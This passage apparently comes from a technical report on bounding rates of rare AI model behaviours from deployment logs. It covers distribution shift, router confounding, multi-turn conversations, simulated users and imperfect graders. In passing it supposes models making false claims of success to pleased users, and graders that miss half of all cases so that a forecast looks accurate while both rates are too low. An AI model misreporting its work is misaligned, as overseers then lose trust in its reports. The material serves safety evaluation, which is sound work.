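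They also show how to convert a ratio limit into a limit on an average, and the same algebra works here. A ratio limit $\Lambda$ implies a chi-square distance of at most $(\Lambda-1)^2/\Lambda$, or 0.5 when $\Lambda=2$. A chi-square limit doesn't imply a ratio limit, as the task-length example shows. A ratio limit of 2 also allows up to a third of all use to move between contexts, so it can permit a large total change even though it tightly limits the change in any single context.

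### Contexts missing from the logs

No ratio limit allows for a wholly new context, because its ratio would be infinite. The developer can handle these by combining the ratio limit with an uncovered share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of current use that has no counterpart in the logs, and assume that the rest satisfies the ratio limit once its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The covered part then has a rate between $\theta_P/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda\theta_P$, and the uncovered part can have any rate, so

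$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta_P}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\Lambda\,\theta_P+\varepsilon.$$

For a replayed rate of 20 per 100,000, the bounds per 100,000 are:

| Uncovered share | Ratio limit of 2 | Ratio limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 40 | 4 to 100 |
| 0.02% | 10 to 60 | 4 to 120 |
| 2% | 9.8 to 2,039 | 3.9 to 2,098 |

With 2% uncovered, choosing $\Lambda=2$ or $\Lambda=5$ makes little difference to the upper bound, because new contexts account for almost all of it. If the developer can defend the claim that at most 1 in 100 uncovered responses shows the behaviour, the upper bound at $\Lambda=2$ falls from 2,039 to 59, and the choice of $\Lambda$ again has a substantial effect.

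The developer can also use the formula when a few contexts have grown by more than $\Lambda$, by counting their excess growth towards $\varepsilon$. In the task-length example, with $\Lambda=2$, the excess would be far less than one in a billion contexts.

The developer must measure $\varepsilon$ in current use. If the uncovered cases are new responses to old contexts, such as file deletions, replaying the logs gives their share under the old mix, and that share can also grow by a factor of $\Lambda$. In the deletion example, agentic use had grown fivefold, so the worst-case interval for the logged mix, 1.18% to 4.18%, did not contain the true rate of 4.9%. With $\Lambda=5$, the lower bound becomes 1.18/5 = 0.24% and the upper bound 5 × 4.18 = 20.9%. This interval contains the true rate but is wide.

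### Separate limits for contexts and outcomes

An environment or grading shift can also change the rate in a given context. A developer could set one limit on the whole difference or a separate limit for each part.

Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, argue for separate limits on the change in contexts and the change in outcomes given the context and action. Their method chooses a decision rule by its worst-case performance over all distributions within both limits. They measure both changes with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. By its chain rule, the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their contexts plus the average divergence between their outcomes given the context. Under a single joint limit, the worst case could therefore be a shift of the full permitted size in outcomes alone or in contexts alone.

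For yes-or-no outcomes, the worst case under a joint limit makes failures more common by the same factor in every context, so information about which contexts are risky doesn't affect the bound. In the chat and agentic example, if the developer assumes only that no combination of context and outcome has become more than three times as likely, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 1.5% = 4.5%. The developer may instead be able to defend two narrower claims, that the agentic share has at most doubled and that the failure rate within each kind of context has risen by at most half. If failure rates within each context stayed the same, the first claim would limit the overall rate to 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Allowing for the increase in the second claim raises this limit to 3%, which is a third lower than the bound under the joint limit, even though the two factors also multiply to 3.

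Mu and colleagues tested their method on data from a US experiment that mailed people reminders to vote. They chose mailings using data from one city and evaluated the choice in cities with quite different populations. The method with separate limits did better than one with a joint limit, which behaved much like ordinary training. In a simulation where the population had hardly changed, however, the method with separate limits did slightly worse than ordinary training. These are tests of choosing actions, so they are only indirect evidence about bounds on a rate. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are hard to set, and suggest basing them on similar datasets or having a person judge whether the worst-case distribution is plausible.

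The Kullback–Leibler limits also exclude contexts that never occur in the logs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) keeps the limits separate but measures each by optimal transport, or how far probability has to move, so new contexts are allowed if they lie near logged ones. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach and notes that the analyst can choose the transport cost to reflect how serious a shift would be.

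As in the smoothness bounds, if $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and turning $P$ into $Q$ moves contexts by an average distance of $w$, then $\theta$ differs from $\theta_P$ by at most $Lw$. With $L=0.002$ and $w=0.05$, the difference is at most 10 per 100,000, but such a small $L$ is again hard to defend for text.

### How far real prompts move

Usage statistics give a rough idea of plausible limits on the ratio. Coursework on Claude.ai fell from 19% to 12% of conversations over a few months, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 19/12, or about 1.6. The ratio for a broad category is an average of the ratios for the contexts inside it, so dividing the category further can raise this minimum but not lower it. For example, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, a ratio of 1.2, but that rise could include a newly popular use that grew from 0.5% to 5% of all conversations, a ratio of 10.

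Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied the prompts themselves, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They took the first prompt of each English conversation between April 2023 and May 2024, and compared samples of 1,000 prompts from different periods, user groups and places. Their main measure, *MAUVE*, compares two sets of texts through their embeddings, and is close to 1 when the sets are alike and close to 0 when the sets barely overlap.

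| Samples compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Different periods | 0.54 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

The difference between periods grew with the time between them. In a small set of examples that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and heavy users often reused templates.

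The figure for places may partly reflect individual users. Both Pennsylvania prompts that Seegmiller and Preum quote ask for scripts about college sports, so a few prolific users could account for much of the difference. A developer with millions of users might see less of this effect, but one with a few large corporate customers might see more.

MAUVE does not convert into $\delta$, $\Lambda$ or $\chi^2$, so these results show that context shift is common but do not determine which limit to use. A larger shift also did not always have a larger effect. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on data like the test prompts. The mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons when the shift was between periods and 87% when it was between groups of users, even though MAUVE shows less shift between the groups. Overlap in the training data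 probably explains some of this difference, because the models for different periods shared their earlier prompts. The abstract's "73% average loss" is the average of such loss rates, not a 73% fall in performance.

### What a representation of the text misses

When current contexts are available, the developer can reweight the logs to match them. In practice, the developer matches a numerical summary of each context, such as an embedding, and the summary may leave out whatever triggers the behaviour. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides the shift into an *observable* part, which is the change in the summary, $h(X)$, and an *unobservable* part, which is everything else that has changed. The unobservable part may be information in the text that the summary loses or something outside the text, such as who wrote it.

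Standard corrections deal only with the observable part. Let $r_s$ and $m_s$ be the probability ratio and the behaviour rate given only the summary, and let $r$ and $m$ be the same quantities given everything relevant. Reweighting by the summary gives $\theta_s=\mathbb{E}_P[r_s\,m_s]$, whereas the true rate is $\theta=\mathbb{E}_P[r\,m]$. Among cases with the same summary, $r$ averages to $r_s$ and $m$ averages to $m_s$, so the difference simplifies to

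$$\theta-\theta_s=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(m-m_s)(r-r_s)\big].$$

An omitted variable causes an error only if it changes both how often a context occurs and how often the model misbehaves in it. A new greeting that every user adopts causes no error unless the model responds differently to it.

Chernozhukov and colleagues proved this identity for a broad class of problems, and Lin and colleagues apply it to language models. In the notation used here, their bound is

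$$|\theta-\theta_s|\;\le\;|\rho|\;C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The developer can estimate two of the terms:

- $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(g-m_s)^2]$ is the variation in the labels $g$ that the summary fails to predict.
- $\nu^2=\mathbb{E}_P[r_s^2]$ is the average squared weight, which equals 1 when the summary shows no shift and grows as the measured shift gets larger.

The other three are sensitivity parameters:

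- $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unpredicted variation in the labels that the omitted variables would explain.
- $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which the average squared weight would rise if the weights included the omitted variables.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, $m-m_s$ and $r-r_s$. Setting it to 1 allows for the worst case, in which the contexts whose growth the summary misses are also the ones whose risk it misses.

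If the summary contains no information at all, $\nu$ is 1 and the expression reduces to the chi-square bound.

Two formulas in Lin and colleagues' paper disagree with those of Chernozhukov and colleagues. First, Lin and colleagues define $\rho$ as the *squared* correlation but square it again in the inequality. If the correlation is 0.5, the printed definition gives a margin half as wide as it should be, and the interval could miss the true value. Second, they write the worst case as the margin added to the fully corrected performance, which is the unknown quantity. Chernozhukov and colleagues centre the interval on the estimate $\theta_s$, as the identity requires. Lin and colleagues probably did the same in their experiments, because they say their method reduces to the standard correction when the sensitivity parameters are zero. The bound should therefore use the plain correlation for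 $\rho$ and $\theta_s$ as the centre.

### The test on mathematics problems

Lin and colleagues tried the bound on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. They expected the model to have seen these problems during training. The target was MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of the problems. Its simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, while its hard version changes the reasoning needed.

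The standard correction overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, and by more on the hard one. This is direct evidence that reweighting by a summary can leave a substantial error that makes a model look better than it is.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the bound would have helped, because Lin and colleagues already knew the results on the altered problems and increased the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ until the bound reached them. A large enough product will cover any gap of this sort, so a real test would have to set the values before the results are known.

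They also compared several ways of summarising the problems, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. For most of them, $\nu^2$ was close to 1 on the hard version, meaning almost no measured shift, because the summaries did not capture the different reasoning that the hard problems needed. GPT-4.1's summary showed a much larger measured shift and needed the smallest allowance for omitted variables. A developer who sees a low measured shift therefore cannot tell from that alone whether little has changed or the summary is poor.

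### Comparing omitted variables with measured ones

The developer must choose values for $C_Y$ and $C_D$. One way is *benchmarking*, which compares omitted variables with measured ones. The developer removes a known feature, such as the number of tools, from the summary and calculates how strong it would have been as an omitted variable. The bound is then justified only if no variable still missing from the summary is stronger than this feature. Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking for large models. For smaller models, they compare a simple summary with a richer one. They used such benchmarks to train models, not to predict GPT-4.1's results.

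Subject knowledge can also supply the values. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, raised net financial assets by about $9,000. The estimate could be wrong if employers that offer these plans differ in other ways. They reasoned from the usual size of employers' contributions that such differences might explain 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% in eligibility. The resulting error could reach about $4,200, which would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

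Percentages like these are misleading for rare behaviours. Take a behaviour that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses both in the logs and after correction, with $\nu^2=1.11$. If omitted variables explain 1% of the remaining variation in the labels and raise the average squared weight by 10%, the margin is 47 per 100,000, more than twice the rate. One per cent is a lot here. Even if the behaviour occurs in only a tenth of contexts, knowing which tenth explains just 0.18% of the variation in the labels, because most responses in those contexts still don't show the behaviour. Developers should probably choose $C_Y$ by judging how much the rate could differ between contexts and converting that difference to a percentage of variation explained.

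### Whether measured shift predicts unmeasured shift

Benchmarking assumes that measured and unmeasured changes are similar in size. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) checked this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 25 hypotheses and 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from the first to predict the result at the second. From the second site, they used only participants' characteristics, such as age and education.

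Reweighting by these characteristics did not reliably bring estimates closer to the target result, and the prediction intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Intervals that should have contained the target result 95% of the time did so less often, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the differences between sites.

Jin and colleagues then put both kinds of shift on a common scale. For the measured shift $t_X$, they divided the change in each characteristic's average by its standard deviation and took the root mean square. For the unmeasured shift, they took the change in the average result that the characteristics did not explain and divided it by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. The measured shift was usually the larger of the two. This suggests the interval

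$$\theta_s\;\pm\;t_X\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. Such intervals contained the target result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a Kullback–Leibler limit also reached 95%, but were much wider.

They attribute the agreement to many small, unrelated differences between the sites. Such random changes move every standardised average by a similar amount, so the averages a researcher can measure indicate how far the others have probably moved. Some of the agreement may also come from sampling noise, which affects both measures in these fairly small studies and would almost vanish in a log of millions of responses.

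Jin and colleagues limit the finding to such natural variation, and say it may fail when, for example, recruitment shifts from students to middle-aged people. Changes in how people use a language model are often more like that shift. A new tool, a lower price or a large customer's template pushes the mix of contexts in one direction, and may change the behaviour through something the developer doesn't measure. The rule is more plausible for ordinary drift between two weeks in which nothing was launched.

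Even then, the bound is too coarse for rare behaviours. For a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 20 per 100,000, $s$ is about 1.4 percentage points. If the measured features have moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, the margin is 141 per 100,000, seven times the rate. A developer with several past releases might get a better limit from the errors of earlier forecasts, which already include whatever the measured features missed.

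## Hidden causes of logged choices and conversations of many turns

A feature missing from the logs can also affect which model answered. Many developers run several models at once, and either the user or a router (a program that assigns each request to a model) chooses between them. Suppose the router estimates how hard each task is, sends the hard ones mostly to the older model, and doesn't store its estimates. The newer model will then look safer in the logs than it would be if it handled every request. Statisticians call it *confounding* when an unrecorded factor affects both the choice of model and the outcome.

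Replaying stored contexts and grading only the text of the responses avoids the problem of hidden causes for single responses. The problem remains for user ratings, for tasks whose files nobody can rebuild, and for logs that omit something the model saw, such as its notes from earlier chats. Assigning models at random, as in Jin and Syrgkanis's small experiment, also removes the problem, but only for the requests in the experiment.

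### One choice of model

Let $e(x)$ be the share of requests with recorded context $x$ that went to the new model, which the developer can compute from the logs. Let $e(x,u)$ be the probability that a request goes to the new model given both $x$ and the hidden factor $u$. If the developer knew $e(x,u)$, they could find the new model's failure rate over all requests by weighting each of its failures by $1/e(x,u)$, because the hard tasks it seldom received would then count for more.

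The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of the choice:

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into limits on the unknown weight $1/e(x,u)$, though they print the lower and upper limits the wrong way round. It is simplest to state the limits for $W=e(x)/e(x,u)$, the true weight divided by the one the logs suggest:

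$$\underbrace{e(x)+\frac{1-e(x)}{\Gamma}}_{\alpha}\;\le\;W\;\le\;\underbrace{e(x)+\Gamma\,(1-e(x))}_{\beta}.$$

To get the bounds, the analyst searches the permitted weights for those that make the failure rate lowest and highest. *Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (2022) describes this as an adversarial version of inverse weighting. For each context, the problem is

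$$\min_W \text{ or } \max_W\ \ \mathbb{E}[\,W g\mid \text{new model},\,x\,]\quad\text{with}\quad \alpha\le W\le\beta,\quad \mathbb{E}[\,W\mid \text{new model},\,x\,]=1.$$

The last condition holds because $e(x,u)$ has to average to $e(x)$. If the new model failed on a share $p$ of the requests it handled, the solution is

$$\max\{\alpha p,\;1-\beta(1-p)\}\;\le\;\text{rate}\;\le\;\min\{\beta p,\;1-\alpha(1-p)\}.$$

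*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also derives sharp, closed-form bounds for other kinds of policies and outcomes, and notes that a looser bound can lead to an overcautious choice of policy.

Suppose the new model received 20% of agentic requests and failed on 4% of those. With $\Gamma=2$, its chance of receiving a particular request, given everything the router saw, was between 1 in 9 and 1 in 3. $W$ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.8, so the model's failure rate over all agentic requests is between 2.4% and 7.2%.

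Two hidden groups of tasks are enough to produce the upper figure. Suppose 60% of agentic tasks are long, and the router sent the new model 1 in 9 of the long tasks and 1 in 3 of the short ones. That makes 20% overall, as in the log, but only a third of the tasks the new model received were long. If it fails on 12% of long tasks and never on short ones, the logged failure rate is 4%, while the rate over all agentic tasks is 0.6 × 12% = 7.2%.

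This result can also be calculated from the new model's rate on the requests it handled. That rate is 4% on 20% of requests, and $\Gamma$ allows the rate on the other 80% to be up to twice as high, so the overall rate is at most 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the marginal sensitivity model amounts to assuming, as here, that the missing outcomes are a limited reweighting of the observed ones.

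Now add chat requests, which make up the other half of use. The new model received 80% of them and failed on 1%.

| Γ | Chat | Agentic | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% to 1.2% | 2.4% to 7.2% | 1.65% to 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.84% to 1.8% | 1.44% to 16.8% | 1.14% to 9.3% |
| No limit | 0.8% to 20.8% | 0.8% to 80.8% | 0.8% to 50.8% |

The chat interval is narrower because the new model handled most chat requests, which leaves fewer outcomes unobserved. Without a limit on $\Gamma$, the intervals are the worst-case bounds. The overall upper bound is $(0.8+1.7\,\Gamma)\%$, so if the developer's standard is 5%, the breakdown value of $\Gamma$ is about 2.5.

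### Γ and the ratio limit on contexts

$\Gamma$ concerns the choice of model within a recorded context, whereas the ratio limit $\Lambda$ concerns how common each context is in the logs and in current use. A router that assigns models by coin flip has $\Gamma=1$ even if the mix of contexts has changed completely since. A router with a hidden difficulty score may have $\Gamma=5$ in a week when the mix is exactly what it is now. If both problems are present, the developer needs both limits. In the example, $\Gamma=2$ raises the upper bound for the logged mix from 2.5% to 4.2%, and $\Lambda=2$ would then double it to 8.4%. (Several papers use the letter $\Lambda$ for Tan's parameter, so the two are easy to confuse.)

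$\Gamma$ can also differ between models of confounding. Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares any two values of the hidden factor, while Tan's compares each value with the average. In the example, the odds of getting the new model are 1 to 2 for short tasks and 1 to 8 for long ones, so Rosenbaum's $\Gamma$ must be at least 4, while Tan's is 2. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that Rosenbaum's condition is stronger than Tan's for the same $\Gamma$.

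Both limits are demanding because they have to hold for every case. If the router's odds rise steadily with a difficulty score that has no maximum, no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) raises this objection and limits the average strength of the confounding instead. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) argues that intervals under Tan's model are often so wide that they include "no effect" even when confounding is weak. But an average limit, like the chi-square distance, can miss a large change in a small group of requests.

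Past experiments can narrow the bounds even if they recorded too little to answer the question alone. In *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim combine confounded logs that contain two features of each case with experiments that recorded only one feature each. In their artificial example, the quantity of interest was 0.81. The logs alone gave a lower bound of 0.405. Adding the first experiment raised the bound to 0.765, and adding the second raised it to 0.805.

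### How uncertainty compounds over turns

Suppose that at each turn, 95% of the current model's replies have a comparable logged reply to the same conversation so far. The logs then cover $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of ten-turn conversations from start to finish. If graders label whole conversations, the worst-case interval is about 40 percentage points wide for ten-turn conversations and 64 points wide for 20-turn conversations.

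The loss is smaller for a rate per response, because the turns before a conversation leaves the logged paths still count. Over ten turns, about 24% of responses are uncovered. The calculation also assumes that conversations leave those paths at the same 5% rate at every turn. If one unusual kind of conversation accounts for all the uncovered responses, the uncovered share could stay close to 5% regardless of length. A developer should therefore count uncovered conversations directly instead of multiplying per-turn rates.

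In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) treats coverage as the main constraint on working from a fixed log. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends estimating intervals and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

Uncertainty in the weights also compounds over turns. In the chat example, $\Gamma=2$ allowed a true weight of up to 1.2 times the recorded one. If the router chooses a model afresh at every turn, the true weight of a ten-turn conversation could be up to $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times the recorded one. A behaviour seen in 20 of every 100,000 such conversations could then have a true rate of up to about 124 per 100,000. Kallus and Zhou warn that limits multiplied over steps in this way may be too conservative to use, and that they grow indefinitely as the sequence gets longer.

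The hidden cause has to push in the same direction at every turn to reach the factor of 6.2. A lasting trait of the user can do this, as *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows with a toy example. In a version of the example adapted to models, half of all users are easy to please and always give a good rating, and the other half never do. At each turn, easy users get the newer model with probability 59% and the others with probability 41%, which is $\Gamma=2$ in Rosenbaum's sense. Neither model affects the ratings.

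Among ten-turn conversations that used the newer model throughout, easy users outnumber the others by $2^{5} = 32$ to 1. Standard off-policy evaluation would estimate the rate of good ratings at 97% for always using the newer model and 3% for always using the older one. The true rate is 50% for both, and no amount of data of the same kind would correct the error.

### Confounding in a single decision

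Namkoong and colleagues therefore allow confounding at only one known step. They also need this restriction for computation, because with several confounded steps the worst case involves products of unknown ratios, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex, and their method can't solve it. They justify the restriction in practice with an example from medicine, where a doctor may use unrecorded impressions for the first decision and follow a standard protocol after that.

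The assumption suits a chat service where users choose a model once and keep it. The user's patience may affect that choice and every later message, but the model's replies depend only on the conversation. As long as the log stores the model's full input, the choice of model is the only confounded decision. A router that chooses a model again at each turn would violate the assumption.

The simplest bound multiplies each outcome's weight by $\Gamma$ or $1/\Gamma$, whichever is worse. Namkoong and colleagues tighten this bound by changing only the missing outcomes, as in the 20% and 80% calculation above. For each option at the confounded step, they fit a regression that predicts the final outcome but penalises errors $\Gamma$ times as heavily when the outcome falls below the prediction. This lowers the prediction to a lower bound for the people who received another option.

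They tested whether to give antibiotics at the start of treatment, using a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with up to five decisions per patient. They built in confounding of strength 5. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the simple bound supported that conclusion only below 1.75. In a two-decision simulator of speech therapy for autistic children, with no actual confounding, the corresponding limits were 2.78 for their bounds and 1.32 for the simple bound.

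These are good results, but in both simulators the confounding occurred exactly where the method assumes it does. The method also needs overlap at the other steps, and Namkoong and colleagues report that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps.

### Long-running systems

Kallus and Zhou avoid products by considering a process that runs indefinitely. Let $w(s)$ be how many times as often the process is in state $s$ under the policy of interest as under the logged one. In the long run, the flow into each state must match the time spent there, which gives one equation per state. The equations contain the unknown weights $1/e$, which $\Gamma$ limits. The bounds are the lowest and highest average outcomes over every $w$ that satisfies the equations for some permitted weights. Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp.

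Checking one candidate $w$ takes a linear program, but finding the extreme candidates is a hard non-convex problem, so the experiments are small. The first is a random walk between two states with rewards of 1 and 2 and a true average reward of 1.5. A hidden factor shifts the probability of one action from 1/4 to 3/4, but the choice looks like a coin flip in the logs. In every version of the walk tested, the bounds contained 1.5 at $\Gamma=3$, the smallest value that allows for this much confounding.

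The second is a grid of nine squares with a hidden wind, with logs of 250 to 10,000 steps. The bounds stabilised as the logs grew, but the bias from limited data tended to be larger at higher values of $\Gamma$. A conversation has vastly more than nine possible states, so the method is far from able to handle raw text. It might suit an agent that runs continuously and has a few recorded states, such as "working", "waiting for approval" and "stuck".

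It also essentially assumes that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. That still allows a fixed trait of each person, such as socio-economic status, or a factor that varies at random from step to step. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, instead require hidden factors to be *memoryless*, meaning that they don't depend on the past once the current recorded state is known. This rules out lasting traits unless the recorded state captures them. An advantage of this condition is that the logs can be used to partly test it. If a hidden trait persists, older history should help to predict what happens next, even given the current recorded state. Under some further conditions, they prove that the hidden factors are memoryless exactly when older history adds nothing to the prediction. If the test fails, they advise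 adding recent history to the state, or collecting better measurements instead of using their bounds.

If the recorded state is the whole conversation so far, there is no older history left to test, so the data pass automatically even if a lasting trait such as impatience affects every turn.

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit what happens after an action instead of how the action came about. They let the probability of each next state change by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. This covers an environment shift as well as confounding, and the bounds are sharp for any number of actions, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou's are sharp for two and can be loose for more. At each step, the worst-case expected value of the next state is

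$$\frac1\Lambda\,(\text{ordinary average})+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)(\text{average of the worst }\tfrac{1}{\Lambda+1}\text{ of next states}).$$

With $\Lambda=2$, the worst-case average is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third. The analyst applies this formula at each step, using the next step's worst case as input. If a rare failure depends on one user message, its rate can rise by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. If each of ten messages can make the failure more likely, the rate can rise by a factor of up to $\Lambda^{10}$, even when the bounds are sharp.

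Bennett and colleagues tested three estimators of the bound on a small simulated control problem with 20,000 recorded steps. Their preferred estimator had the lowest error at every $\Lambda$. At $\Lambda=1$ its mean squared error was about one-fiftieth of the next best estimator's, but at $\Lambda=8$ it was only 9% lower, well within the variation between runs.

All these methods assume a limit on the strength of the confounding. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold for confounding of any strength. These bounds are wide, so he uses them to look for errors in patient simulators, much as worst-case bounds can expose a wrong estimate. A developer could test simulated users in the same way.

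### When the current model replies differently

Suppose a user asked for help with a database error, the logged model asked which database it was, and the user answered "Postgres". Given the same request, the current model starts editing a file without asking. The user's next message in the log then answers a question the current model didn't ask, and the user would have written something else. The rest of the logged conversation doesn't show what the current model would face.

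Single-turn replay, as Williams and colleagues use it, avoids this mismatch, but the earlier replies in each context still come from the old model. This can hide a problem that, once it occurs, becomes more likely in later replies. Suppose a false claim in the first reply raises the chance of one in the second from 1% to 30%. The old model made a false claim in 2% of first replies, and the current model does so in 10%.

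- Replaying second turns from the logs gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.6%.
- In real use, the rate at the second turn is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1% = 3.9%.

Replaying only first turns would give the correct 10%, since no earlier reply comes before them. Developers should therefore report first turns separately. A large change in first-turn results suggests that the logged contexts for later turns are out of date.

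The alternative is to have a second language model play the user, so that the whole conversation follows from the current model's replies. This removes the old model's influence but adds the simulated user's errors. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these errors for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal, and gave it to the simulator. They then had a language model describe how each real or simulated user behaved, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and simulated users across these clusters, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

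| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b, mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

On coding, the best simulator was about nine times further from the real users than other real users were, and on writing it was about twenty times further. UserLM-8b's figures may be too favourable because its training data overlap with the test data. The reported distances are safer to compare with each other than to read as absolute values. By definition, this divergence can be at most a quarter of the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences printed beside it in the paper. For GPT-5.4 on coding, that limit would be 0.13.

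Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants rather than from the simulators. The real users were talking to OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model. Real users would also have behaved differently with another assistant. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't include this difference in assistants.

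Mehri and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by their descriptions at least 91% of the time, for every simulator. On an even mix of the two, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. In a rough comparison with the earlier bounds, a distance that large would make a bound based on total variation alone useless.

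Many of the differences between simulated and real users may not affect the behaviour a developer is measuring. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when simulating a user, thanked the assistant too much, exchanged too many pleasantries, and was too rarely curt or commanding. This probably matters little for measuring security mistakes in code, but it could matter a lot for measuring false claims of success if a model is more likely to make them to a user who seems pleased, or to admit a failure when a blunt user demands proof.

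Running a second simulator is a weak check, because the simulators resemble one another. In 30% of comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than any simulator's distance from the real users. Two simulators can therefore produce the same rate and both be wrong. Mixing simulators helped slightly when they behaved differently.

A developer can limit the error from simulated users by using them only for responses that the logs don't cover. Suppose that in the ten-turn conversations, where 24% of responses are uncovered, the behaviour rate is 20 per 100,000 in the covered part and simulated users give 30 per 100,000 in the rest. If the developer assumes that the simulated rate is wrong by at most a factor of 5 in either direction, the true rate for the uncovered part is between 6 and 150 per 100,000, and the overall rate is between 17 and 51 per 100,000. Without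 the simulation, the worst-case upper bound would be about 24,000 per 100,000. The developer needs evidence for the factor of 5, and the best source is probably an earlier release, for which the developer can compare the simulated rate with what real users later encountered.

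## Uncertain labels and incomplete logs

The bounds so far treat the recorded labels as correct. When a language model grades the responses, the developer measures the share that the grader flags. Williams and colleagues, for instance, say that their rates are the outputs of fixed GPT-5 Thinking graders, which they validated but which may be imperfect. They test a forecast of the flag rate by running the same graders before and after a release. But if the graders miss half of all cases both times, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are far too low.

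### What flags show without outside evidence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that flags alone put no limit on the true rate of a behaviour. Suppose a grader flags 200 of every 100,000 responses. The flags may be unrelated to the behaviour, with the grader flagging responses at the same rate whether or not they show it. The log would then look the same at any true rate, so the identified set runs from 0 to 1.

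The proof is the same for several graders. Let $p(v)$ be the share of responses that receive a pattern of verdicts $v$, and let $f_1(v)$ and $f_0(v)$ be that share among responses with and without the behaviour. Then

$$p(v)=\theta f_1(v)+(1-\theta)f_0(v),$$

and $f_1=f_0=p$ solves this equation for every $\theta$. It doesn't help to assume that graders flag real cases at least as often as harmless responses, because "at least as often" includes equally often. Without outside evidence, a procedure that reports valid 95% confidence intervals must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

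Agreement between graders doesn't help either, because they may make the same mistakes. A method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 combines several raters' labels into one by assuming that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. That assumption is hard to defend for language models, which share much of their training data. In the paper's application, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 texts for toxicity, and experts determined the true labels. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts and flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless ones. If their errors had been independent, with each model's error rates unchanged, these figures would have been about 4.5% and 0.3%.

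### Bounds from a grader's accuracy

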